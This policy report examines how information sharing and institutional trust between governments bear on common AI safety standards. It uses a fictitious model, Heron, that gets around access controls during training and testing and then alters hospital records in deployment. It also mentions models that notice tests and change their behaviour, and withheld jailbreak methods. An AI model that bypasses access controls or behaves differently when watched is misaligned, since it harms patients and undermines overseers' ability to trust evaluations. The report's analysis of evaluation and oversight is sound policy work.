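# Data sharing and trust between governments as conditions for common AI safety standards

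## What are common AI safety standards, and why would they depend on shared information and trust?

An AI safety standard is an agreed requirement or method, voluntary or binding, for testing, documenting or limiting the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A standard becomes common when several countries use it, so that a test result or an incident report from one country means the same thing in another. Demand for common standards comes largely from where AI is developed and where it is used. Institutions in a handful of countries develop, evaluate and govern many of the most influential models, as the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* points out, while people use those models in many societies that have little say over the standards.

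On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published in full by the Government of the Netherlands. Together with nine companies, they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), publication of non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and work towards a common classification of incidents. The declaration is non-binding. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa predicted that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories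 included both standards and information sharing but did not specify whether one has to come before the other.

### What a standard covers and who writes it

Most AI safety standards cover test methods, risk thresholds, documentation or incident reporting. A test method specifies how to set up the tasks in an evaluation (a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves), how many attempts the model gets and how to score them. A risk threshold is the result at which a developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Documentation standards specify what developers write down and who gets to read it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary scheme of this kind, and its page *Inside AI risk management* says the aim is to make developers' risk measures transparent and comparable. Incident reporting standards define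 what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom and how fast.

Governments write binding rules, such as the European Union's AI Act. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE write technical documents that companies may choose to follow. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and at the 2024 Seoul summit leading developers made joint commitments on capability thresholds and release decisions. Trade law uses "standard" more narrowly. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gives the World Trade Organization's definition, under which compliance with a standard is not mandatory. But Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025) note in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* that a government can turn a voluntary standard into a legal requirement just by citing it in legislation.

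### One model, three governments

Suppose a company in one country builds a model called Heron, a government institute in a second country tests it, and hospitals in a third buy it. Heron and its numbers are fictitious. The institute gives Heron 200 attempts at tasks where an access control blocks the way to its goal, and Heron gets around the control in three of them. This 1.5% failure rate is below the institute's 2% limit, so Heron passes. Some months later, while running patient scheduling at a hospital in the third country, Heron gets around a real access control and alters records.

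Regulators in the buying country can read the hospital's logs but cannot see the three failures, because the institute published only the pass and had promised the developer to keep the other results confidential. The regulators also have no power to order a foreign company to open its files.

The testing institute holds all 200 transcripts, but it cannot see what happens at the hospital or tell whether the hospital bought the version it tested. The ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, observes in *AI Standards for Global Impact* that models are now updated weekly, so annual certificates quickly become outdated.

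The developer's engineers had logged a similar escape during training. The home government has legal power over the developer, but whether it ever learns of that escape depends on its own law. No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed such laws, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo* on how the two superpowers might tame AI. The commentary is no more reassuring about China, where the state has wide powers over companies, but several agencies divide the oversight and many of the best technical experts work in private institutes with no authority to demand access to models.

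Part of the problem is domestic. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment may have missed confidential channels, but a government without a domestic channel for these reports has little to share with other governments.

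An investigator with all three records would see the same behaviour in training, testing and use, but each government alone has an isolated event or nothing.

### Safety information and personal data

The records in the Heron case are safety information: test methods, test results, incident reports and risk assessments about AI systems. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had a similar scope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces the wording, which covers "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". Personal data, by contrast, is information about identifiable people. Writers on trade and privacy often mean personal data by "data sharing" or "data flows", while writers on AI safety often do not, which causes much confusion.

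Both senses occur in the best-known international text on the subject. The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019, and the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is non-binding but carries a political commitment, as the law firm's note Cuatrecasas' *OECD updates AI principles* (2024) explains. The passage on co-operation between countries is the OECD's *International co-operation for trustworthy AI (Principle 2.5)*. Under it, governments should:

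- co-operate actively, with developing countries and other stakeholders included, to advance the OECD's principles;
- foster the sharing of AI knowledge in the OECD and in other global and regional forums;
- promote global technical standards that many stakeholders develop by consensus;
- develop internationally comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment.

In this principle, "share information" refers to sharing knowledge about AI. The OECD's rationale adds that co-operation can contribute to "transborder flows of data with trust" that safeguard privacy, security and intellectual property. Here, "data" means the raw material of AI systems, and "trust" means confidence that the data will stay protected after it leaves the country. The OECD recommends both sharing and standards, but the principle does not make sharing a condition for standards.

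Chin and colleagues treat cross-border data flows as a separate policy domain, alongside education and self-driving vehicles. In practice, these flows overlap somewhat with the sharing of safety information. A report on the Heron incident that names patients contains personal data, so privacy law governs its transfer. Once the hospital removes the names, the rest is safety information, which may still be secret for commercial or security reasons.

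### Four depths of alignment

A guide from APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, mentions an OECD list of eleven forms of regulatory co-operation and a New Zealand spectrum that runs from unilateral action to full harmonisation. For AI safety standards, it is enough to distinguish four levels of co-operation: a shared vocabulary, shared test methods, acceptance of each other's test results, and a single rule that governments enforce jointly.

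Governments do not yet fully share a vocabulary for AI safety. ISO, IEEE, the OECD and the American standards agency NIST all define terms for risk, control and evidence, but according to ITU these vocabularies overlap only in part, and translating among them is slow and error-prone. After the Seoul summit, an Atlantic Council analysis found no consensus even on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or "general purpose" one.

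Countries that define an AI incident differently will record different events. The World Internet Conference defines an incident as an event that leads to consequences such as injury, infringement of rights or property loss. By that definition Heron's behaviour at the hospital is an incident, but its escape during training, which harmed nobody, is not. A country that also counts near misses would record both. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an internationally recognised set of risk categories and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for ranking nuclear events as a precedent. To agree on common terms, governments need to share only definitions and classification tables, most of which are public. Reading another government's definition takes hardly any trust, though a careful reader will want some evidence that officials apply it as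 written.

**Shared test methods.** Institutes in different countries run the same tasks under the same settings and score them by the same rules. To do this, they must share the tasks, the software, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. The receiving institute can run the test itself, so it doesn't have to trust other institutes' results. But the sending institute has to trust the recipient to keep the material confidential, because developers could train their models on leaked tasks, and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous material. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues more generally that sensitive technical information is dual-use by nature, and concludes that any workable regime needs tiered access, controlled sharing or delayed release.

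Governments can use the same testing method and still reach different conclusions. ITU gives the example of joint tests by Japan and the UK, which examined whether language models' guardrails work in languages other than English. The two countries' different risk thresholds affected the work. NAAIMES, the international network of government-backed AI safety institutes, has also run joint tests.

**Acceptance of each other's results.** At this depth, the buying country accepts the institute's passing result and lets its hospitals use Heron without running its own test. The usual legal form is mutual recognition, under which each party accepts the other's tests or approvals without repeating them. A related form is equivalence, in which one country finds that another's different rules or checks achieve the same level of protection.

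The buying country learns little from a pass alone. Three failures in 200 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3% for the true failure rate, so the institute could not be sure that Heron was under the institute's 2% limit. A buying country with a limit of 0.1% would have refused the model on the same evidence. Buying countries therefore need to know the verdict, the failure count, the exact version tested, the access that the developer allowed, and any later changes.

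The buying country also has to believe the people who produced these records. Institutional trust is one authority's well-founded expectation that another is competent, impartial and discreet, and will share information in return. Trade law covers at least competence. In *The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, quotes a clause that calls for "adequate and enduring technical competence" in the exporting country's testing bodies, so that the buying country can have confidence in their results. APEC finds that countries accept foreign laboratory tests more often than they recognise foreign laws, and that recognising each other's laws works well where trust in each other's institutions is high.

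**One rule, jointly enforced.** All three countries would now apply the same limit to Heron and would suspend the model together if it failed. They would also have to share evidence of compliance, including inspection reports, the developer's internal logs and investigation files. Governments would lose some freedom, and the OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* counts loss of sovereignty, real or perceived, among the costs of co-operation. Each government would have to trust the others to act against their own companies when that is expensive.

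Checking can replace some of that belief. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs article on slowing the AI race, proposes an international standards body without inspectors. Its members would write the standards into national law, and since laws are public, anyone could check whether a government had adopted them. It is much harder to see from abroad whether a company obeys the law. To check that, Trager would use data from the firms that supply computing power and agreements under which leading developers share information directly.

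A government can cooperate more deeply with some partners than with others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes a narrow coalition for safety thresholds, and a group that includes both the United States and China for process standards, such as plans for incident response. It supports the process standards partly because they foster mutual trust, which would make trust a result of setting standards as well as a condition for it.

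### Two readings of the precondition claim

This report examines the claim that common AI safety standards depend on governments sharing information and trusting each other. On the strong reading, governments cannot align on standards without these conditions. On the weak reading, they can align only to a limited extent. They might agree on a vocabulary and perhaps some tests, but they would not accept each other's test results or enforce standards jointly.

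The strong reading already looks doubtful for shallow forms of alignment. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation. Such general principles committed governments to little, so this is weak evidence about deeper forms of alignment. The Paris Declaration is even weaker evidence, since most of its signatories were already on good terms.

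*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* comes close to the weak reading. It describes global coordination, meaning shared threat models, uniform standards and binding enforcement, as unrealistic given current strategic mistrust, unequal information and diverging priorities. It also argues that coordination can start with domestic or bilateral arrangements and spread as trust grows.

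Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, disputes the need for trust more directly. On this view, a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without requiring either country to trust the other. Restraint would still be rational only if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained. That confidence would have to come from verification, meaning checks that do not depend on the other side's word, and verification requires information.

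Trust and information are therefore separate conditions, though each can partly substitute for the other. Regulators who trust the institute that tested Heron can accept a one-word verdict, while those who don't will want all 200 transcripts. But if the institute distrusts those regulators in return, it will be least willing to hand the transcripts over, for fear of a leak or of helping a competitor.

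Shallow alignment is not always a failure either. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How's view that countries with different regulatory approaches can still agree on evaluation and incident reporting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation, provided that it closes the gaps that arise when AI is developed, deployed and used in different countries. A common definition of an incident and a working channel for reports might have been enough to connect Heron's escape in training with what happened at the hospital.

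A single case of rival governments adopting and applying a common standard without trust or shared information would refute the strong reading. Refuting the weak reading would require a case in which rival governments, also without trust or shared information, accepted each other's test results or enforced a rule together.

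## Which information would governments have to share?

A channel that connected Heron's two escapes would carry incident reports. Governments could also share definitions, test methods, test results and access to the models themselves, and some of these would do far more harm if leaked than others. Most incident definitions are already public, but model weights, the numbers that training produces, amount to a complete copy of the model, and nobody could take them back after a leak.

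### From definitions to model weights

Incident definitions are the least sensitive information governments would have to share. Three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published theirs in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) and labelled the document free to share. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by AI agents that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unlike the World Internet Conference's definition, this one would cover Heron's escape during training. Regulators who know of such differences can compare their incident totals without misreading them.

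Evaluation standards specify which models to test, how to test them and how to interpret the results. They make results from different countries comparable. One example is the guidance that NAAIMES (2026) issued in July. The network wrote it for evaluators outside government, so it had to be public to be useful.

Test software is nearly as safe to share, because it is harmless until somebody loads it with dangerous tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use it. When two institutes with the same software get different results, they can rule out some differences in set-up as the cause.

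Governments need to take more care when sharing risk estimates. The AI Security Institute has published one on cyberattacks that compares closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, while for most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government that tests nothing itself can use this gap to work out roughly how long it has before a new capability becomes freely available. Estimates about a specific kind of misuse are riskier to share; Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that they could encourage a malicious actor to seek unauthorised access to a model.

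Detailed test methods include the tasks and the techniques for drawing out a dangerous capability. They let a second institute repeat the test, but attackers could use the same techniques, and a leaked test takes a lot of work to replace. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the British institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The company being tested could also leak the tasks, since it may see them when they run on its servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing don't protect either side's secrets well enough, and that they protect the evaluators' secrets least.

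How sensitive test results are depends on when governments share them. After a model's release, a country that has bought it can use the results to decide whether its hospitals should keep it. A leak at that point would mostly embarrass the developer, unless the results describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. Sharing the same results before release would give other governments time to prepare their defences. But a leak then would also show competitors what the new model can do, and Thurnherr notes that the results could point them towards research they had not thought promising.

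A foreign institute with access to an unreleased model can run its own tests, but if that access leaks, outsiders can use a model whose safeguards may be unfinished. Leaked weights would do the most harm, because anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Sharing weights would do little to help governments align their standards. An institute that held the weights could test the model without showing its tasks to the developer, but governments do not need to share weights even to enforce a single rule jointly, because inspectors can use controlled access.

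### Thurnherr's two questions

Lara Thurnherr, of King's College London, wrote the best-developed scheme for sorting this material during a 2024 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It is advice to the British and American institutes on what to share with the international network that later became NAAIMES. The first step is to check that sharing would do some good, by building trust, building the partners' capacity or fostering consensus. Two questions about harm follow:

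1. Could the information be sensitive or proprietary?
2. Could it advance research into AI capabilities, or increase national security risks, if it leaked?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, the institute keeps the information out of the network for now, but may still pass it to a trusted ally. If an answer is unclear and neither is yes, the institute decides case by case, according to domestic priorities. Thurnherr calls these three classes "No Brainers", "High Trust" information and the "Gray Area".

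| Class | Thurnherr's examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons about running an institute; evaluation standards; risk management standards; test software; incident definitions |
| "Gray Area" | Preliminary safety research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed test methods; results shared after release |
| "High Trust" | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies; results shared before release; access to unreleased models; weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets |

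Thurnherr would restrict reports of cyberattacks because a detailed one could show a thief how to steal a model, though a less detailed version might be safe to share. Risk management standards are in the first class because they concern how to estimate a risk. Thurnherr argues that how much risk to accept may be a political decision for each country, but that countries should be able to use the evidence to agree on how likely an event is.

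The scheme's weakness is that it considers the benefit of sharing only at the start. A yes to any later question blocks sharing, however much the information might help. The scheme therefore treats a warning that could protect thousands of hospitals the same as a trade secret. Thurnherr concedes that the categories are broad and that narrower ones would leave fewer answers unclear.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

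Thurnherr expected the scheme to need frequent revision, and much of what it assumes has since changed. It assumes that the British and American institutes both know more than their partners because frontier developers are in their own jurisdictions. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain has no major AI developers. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, and that a British official confirmed the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain has since regained access, including to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it now has to consider what Washington will let it see as well as what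 to pass on.

The scheme also leaves the choice to the institutes. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend all use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The department lifted the controls within weeks, but an institute willing to share access could not have overridden them.

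The American institute has changed. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre may still share information with partners in private, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the United States among the ten members of NAAIMES in July. But these changes make the centre a doubtful source even for material that Thurnherr would share by default.

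The gap between open and closed models has narrowed, so keeping a capability secret now gains less time, and leaking some results would do less harm. But leaked techniques for drawing out dangerous behaviour would do more harm, because an attacker could apply them to a capable model on a private computer.

Thurnherr also thought the developers' goodwill would matter less if governments could compel them to hand over information. President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). But the practices NIST, NSA and CISA published the same month, which include notifying the government, are voluntary. The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The British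 institute still has no power to demand a model.

### Openness as the starting point

The Canadian institute starts from the opposite end. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommended that evaluators disclose as much as they can and make deliberate decisions about what to hold back. At a minimum, it wants them to report:

- the purpose of the test and the uses to which it applies;
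- the method, including how they scored the answers;
- the exact model and its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the result;
- any conflict of interest, such as a tie to the developer.

The institute argues that without these details, nobody can trust a result, compare it with others or base a decision on it. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. A government that receives only the two scores could easily prefer the worse model.

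The institute would withhold datasets with dangerous content, insights from adversarial testing that would help an attacker, and test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators can still explain how they built and validated a dangerous dataset, and perhaps add harmless synthetic examples. Test questions are harder to deal with because developers can generate new training material from whatever part of a test is public. The institute therefore concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions will substantially reduce contamination, but it doesn't settle how large. Each withheld question also makes the test harder for others to repeat.

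How much to reveal also depends on who receives the information. The Canadian institute distinguishes among the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. It would let evaluators send even jailbreak methods (ways around a model's safeguards) securely to NAAIMES members. Thurnherr proposes deciding case by case whether to share detailed methods with the network.

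The two sides disagree partly because they are protecting different things. The Canadian list of things to withhold covers dangerous content and the validity of tests, but it doesn't cover developers' trade secrets or treat the period before release separately. Trade secrets and pre-release timing are what put much of Thurnherr's "High Trust" class off limits. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement or law could not follow the Canadian advice in full.

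Withholding information can also create suspicion. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that secret American evaluations leave room for speculation that a company won approval through cronyism or political standing. A foreign government has even fewer ways to rule this out. The Canadian minimum would give outsiders something to check, though it would not remove the suspicion.

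### Sorting three findings

Three invented findings show how these approaches work in practice.

In the first case, an institute discovers a scoring error in a public benchmark that measures how often models refuse dangerous requests. The automatic scorer counts any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, even when dangerous instructions follow. Governments that used the benchmark have therefore overrated their models' safety. The benchmark is already public and the correction would help an attacker very little, so the answer to both of Thurnherr's questions is no. The institute should publish the error and a repaired scorer immediately.

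The second finding is that a model already on sale, if the user words the request in a certain way, gives correct advice on a laboratory step that stops most amateurs from growing a dangerous pathogen. Thurnherr's scheme would normally put a result for a released model in the "Gray Area", but the wording belongs in "High Trust" because it would help someone misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar split in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It would publish the general method and the level of risk, and keep detailed analysis within trusted networks. The wording would go only to those who need it to act, such as the developer and national security agencies, until the developer fixes the weakness or a set period such as 12 months has passed.

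The forum's guidance is less clear about whether to name the model. It favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help, but opposes publishing the name if the model's weakness could significantly increase biological risk. Regulators in a buying country cannot act without the name, so they should get it privately at once, and the public should get it after the repair. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so there is less reason to delay publishing the name.

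The third finding is a cyber result. A model takes over a simulated hospital network in 18 of 20 attempts, three weeks before its release. Thurnherr would share this with a close ally at most, yet hospitals everywhere would benefit most from hearing about it before the release. As a compromise, the institute could tell other governments which kind of attack to expect and which defences failed, but leave out the developer's name and the steps of the attack. Because so few companies build such models, other governments may still work out which one it is, so the institute should first ask the developer to agree.

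After a model's release, the institute could publish the result along with the test conditions. The British institute did this for Zero Energy in December 2026, when GPT-6 Astra, which had also completed it, was already on the market. It disclosed that the simulated network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards, but also that the results probably understated what the models could do. Another government would need all of this information to judge the danger to its own networks.

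### Costs other than leaks

Sharing can do damage even if no recipient leaks the information. If five institutes had all adopted the faulty refusal scorer, their matching results would look like independent confirmation, although all five had made the same mistake. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should scrutinise some results and methods, even if this duplicates work. A common method is safer if at least one institute also tests the same capability with its own method. Thurnherr adds that a strategy may be harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

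Preparing material for partners also takes staff time, and small institutes have little to spare. The American centre, for example, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press.

Developers may also give less information to an institute that passes on too much, or stop cooperating with it, and the British institute would have no legal remedy. The interruptions of 2026 are weak evidence for this, because neither shows a company punishing an institute for sharing. The September request came from the White House. Anthropic left the British institute out of testing before the release of Mythos 5.1, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the institute's director as telling Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had access.

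Developers also stand to gain when governments share test results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies do not want to arrange access differently for each institute, supply the same information more than once or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. An institute could offer a developer one test whose results several governments will use, if the developer lets it share those results.

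## What would make one government rely on another's safety tests?

One safety test can serve several governments only if the other governments believe the result. In the Heron example, a foreign institute has passed the model, and regulators in the buying country must choose between accepting that result and running their own test. A second test would cost money and delay hospitals' use of the model, but a mistaken pass could let an unsafe model into hospitals. The right choice depends on how much the regulators trust the institute and how much damage an error would do.

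### Four parts of institutional trust

A government needs separate evidence that another's testing institute is competent, impartial, discreet and willing to reciprocate, since a highly skilled institute may still be lenient with a favored domestic company, and an honest one may be unable to keep information secret.

An institute is competent if its tests find the faults that are there. The best evidence of this is its record on cases where the examiner already knows the answer. Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests of this kind, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose them for AI evaluators in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, with some hidden in routine work so that evaluators don't know when they are being examined. An examiner could train a model to misbehave in a particular situation and see whether the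 institute notices. This would take many models, because an institute would have to catch 59 planted faults without missing any before a foreign government could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in twenty.

Working records are weaker evidence but require far fewer resources. In its July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the NAAIMES network tells evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, code version and all settings. It also tells them to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results only from another. The network says breaking this rule is among the most common and most consequential mistakes. A foreign institute with the logs could check for this mistake. It could also read the transcripts for signs that the model had noticed the test and changed its behaviour, though a model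 may notice a test without mentioning it.

A foreign institute may also run a test competently without the test being worth running. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results tell us much outside the settings of the test. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should never transfer automatically to another workplace, group of users or jurisdiction. This is a serious objection to accepting foreign passes at all, because the third country's hospitals have their own software, staff and language, and even an excellent foreign test of Heron may not cover any of them. The regulators could partly address the objection by relying on the foreign institute for the model and testing the hospital's installation themselves.

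Outsiders can judge an evaluator's impartiality by looking at who chooses it, who pays it and who can deny it access. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), that private evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". In the same report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists drew a comparison with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. A government institute doesn't need a company's fees, but the British institute still depends on companies' goodwill, and any institute may answer to ministers who want a domestic firm to succeed.

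Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their close family own shares in it, and would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. Companies would pay into a common fund, and an administrator would assign the evaluators. A foreign government can't tell from these rules whether anyone follows them. A testing institute's published finding against an important domestic company is better evidence, because it shows what the institute did when it had a reason to hide the result.

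Discretion is harder to demonstrate, because a clean record may only mean that nobody discovered the leak. Foreign governments can look at the staff's legal duties, the security of the buildings and computers, and the penalties for mishandling secrets. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to pass security checks and work in controlled environments that limit copying. To protect companies' secrets when sharing findings, they would give the oversight body the full report, tell an organisation using the model how it performs in that organisation's setting, and give the public the result, its scope and its limits. They designed these tiers for one country. A foreign regulator that received only what the hospital receives would know how Heron behaved in the test but could not check the institute's work.

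Reciprocity means that the other authority will share as much as it receives and accept results in return. The evidence is what it has sent in the past, how quickly, and whether it has accepted inconvenient results. Repeated dealings can sustain reciprocity even between wary partners, since each can stop sharing if the other does. Unlike competence and impartiality, reciprocity does not affect whether a particular passing result is correct.

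### When to accept a foreign pass

Regulators can put the choice between accepting and retesting into a simple rule. A government accepts a foreign pass without retesting when

u × m × (1 − n) × L < R

where:

- u is the chance that the model is unsafe;
- m is the foreign test's miss rate, the share of unsafe models that it passes;
- n is the miss rate of the government's own test;
- L is the loss if an unsafe model goes into use;
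- R is the cost of retesting.

Multiplying u by m gives the chance that the model is unsafe and the foreign institute missed it. A retest helps only if the government's own test then catches the fault, which happens with probability 1 − n. The left side is therefore the average loss that a retest would prevent, and the government should pay for the retest only if that loss exceeds the retest's cost.

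Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in twenty is unsafe, the government's own test misses a fifth of unsafe models, approving an unsafe model would cause a €1 billion loss, and a retest costs €2 million. Whether to retest a model that a foreign institute has already tested then depends on what the government believes about that institute.

| What the government believes | m | Loss a retest would prevent | Decision |
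|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign test misses a fifth of unsafe models | 0.2 | €8 million | Retest |
| Shared methods show that it misses 4% | 0.04 | €1.6 million | Accept |
| It misses 4%, but there is a 10% chance that the institute passes its own country's firm regardless | 0.136 | €5.44 million | Retest |

The miss rate m is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136, because there is a 10% chance that the institute would pass any model from the firm and a 90% chance that it would miss the usual 4%.

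The government is indifferent between relying on the institute's tests and retesting when m is 0.05. If the institute has a technical miss rate of 4%, a chance of favouritism of just over 1% is enough to justify a retest. Even if its tests never missed a fault, the government would stop relying on them once the chance of favouritism passed 5%. With stakes this high, an institute that wants foreign governments to use its results may gain more from protecting its independence than from improving its tests.

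A government's ability to keep secrets matters indirectly, because a government that can't be trusted with the logs has to guess m. Reciprocity can change the decision. Suppose the partner accepts the buying country's own passes in return, and this saves the buying country's companies €4 million for each foreign pass its regulators accept. Accepting a pass now avoids €6 million in costs, which is more than the €5.44 million, so the government accepts it despite the possible favouritism. Hospitals would bear the extra risk while exporters received the savings, which is a reason to keep trade ministries out of such decisions.

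The rule assumes that the two tests make independent errors, but institutes that share a method also share its mistakes, as with the faulty refusal scorer. Suppose the government's own test catches only a tenth of the unsafe models that the foreign test misses. When m is 0.2, a retest prevents a loss of just €1 million, so under the rule the government would accept the foreign pass. But the average loss from a mistaken foreign pass is €10 million, and repeating the same test would leave €9 million of it. The government should spend its money on a different test. Sharing methods can lower m while also making a retest less useful.

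The rule also ignores false alarms, in which a test fails a safe model. If a retest wrongly failed 5% of safe models and each error cost the hospitals €10 million, retesting would cost almost €0.5 million more than R. The rule makes a smaller simplification by using the chance before anyone has tested the model as u. Counting only models that have passed the foreign test would raise the figures in the table by about 5% at most and wouldn't change any of the decisions.

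The stakes matter as much as the institute's quality. For an office tool whose failure would cost €100 million, even the test that misses a fifth of unsafe models would be good enough, since a retest would prevent a loss of only €0.8 million on average. A government can reasonably accept an institute's pass for one use and refuse it for another. Countries without an institute would have to build one before they could retest. They may instead accept a pass that they have little reason to believe, or keep the model out. In a non-binding statement in September 2026, 22 political leaders, from countries including Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, called for trusted evaluation capabilities in all regions, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

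Nobody can confidently estimate m for frontier models. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex. Until institutes measure their miss rates, the rule is useful mainly for showing which guesses would change a decision.

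### How laboratories earn recognition elsewhere

Importing countries face the same problem with electrical goods, food and building materials, and they rely on a chain of checks developed over decades. The chain starts with the laboratory, which has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body, usually one per country, examines the laboratory and accredits it for specific tests, so accreditation to measure lead in water doesn't cover testing the strength of steel.

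Accreditation bodies check one another. Under the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) document *Evaluation Process*, a team of peers assessed each applicant against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, before the IAF admitted it to its recognition arrangement for certification. ILAC ran a parallel arrangement for laboratories, with continuing peer evaluations to maintain confidence among the signatories. Full membership could take years. Azerbaijan's accreditation centre joined ILAC as an affiliate in October 2012, became an associate in March 2018, and became a full member and signatory only after that.

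Signatories to the ILAC arrangement accept one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a test report from a laboratory accredited by UKAS, the British accreditation body, counts as technically equivalent to one from a laboratory accredited by another signatory. ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* reported 121 signatories representing 122 economies. IntuitionLabs' *ISO/IEC 17025*, a software vendor's guide that cites ILAC, reports more than 114,600 accredited laboratories by 2024.

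On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced ILAC and IAF and took over their arrangements. Its letter to regulators, NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), states that existing recognition continues without interruption and offers a model clause for national laws. The clause requires results from bodies that a signatory has accredited "for the relevant standard and scope".

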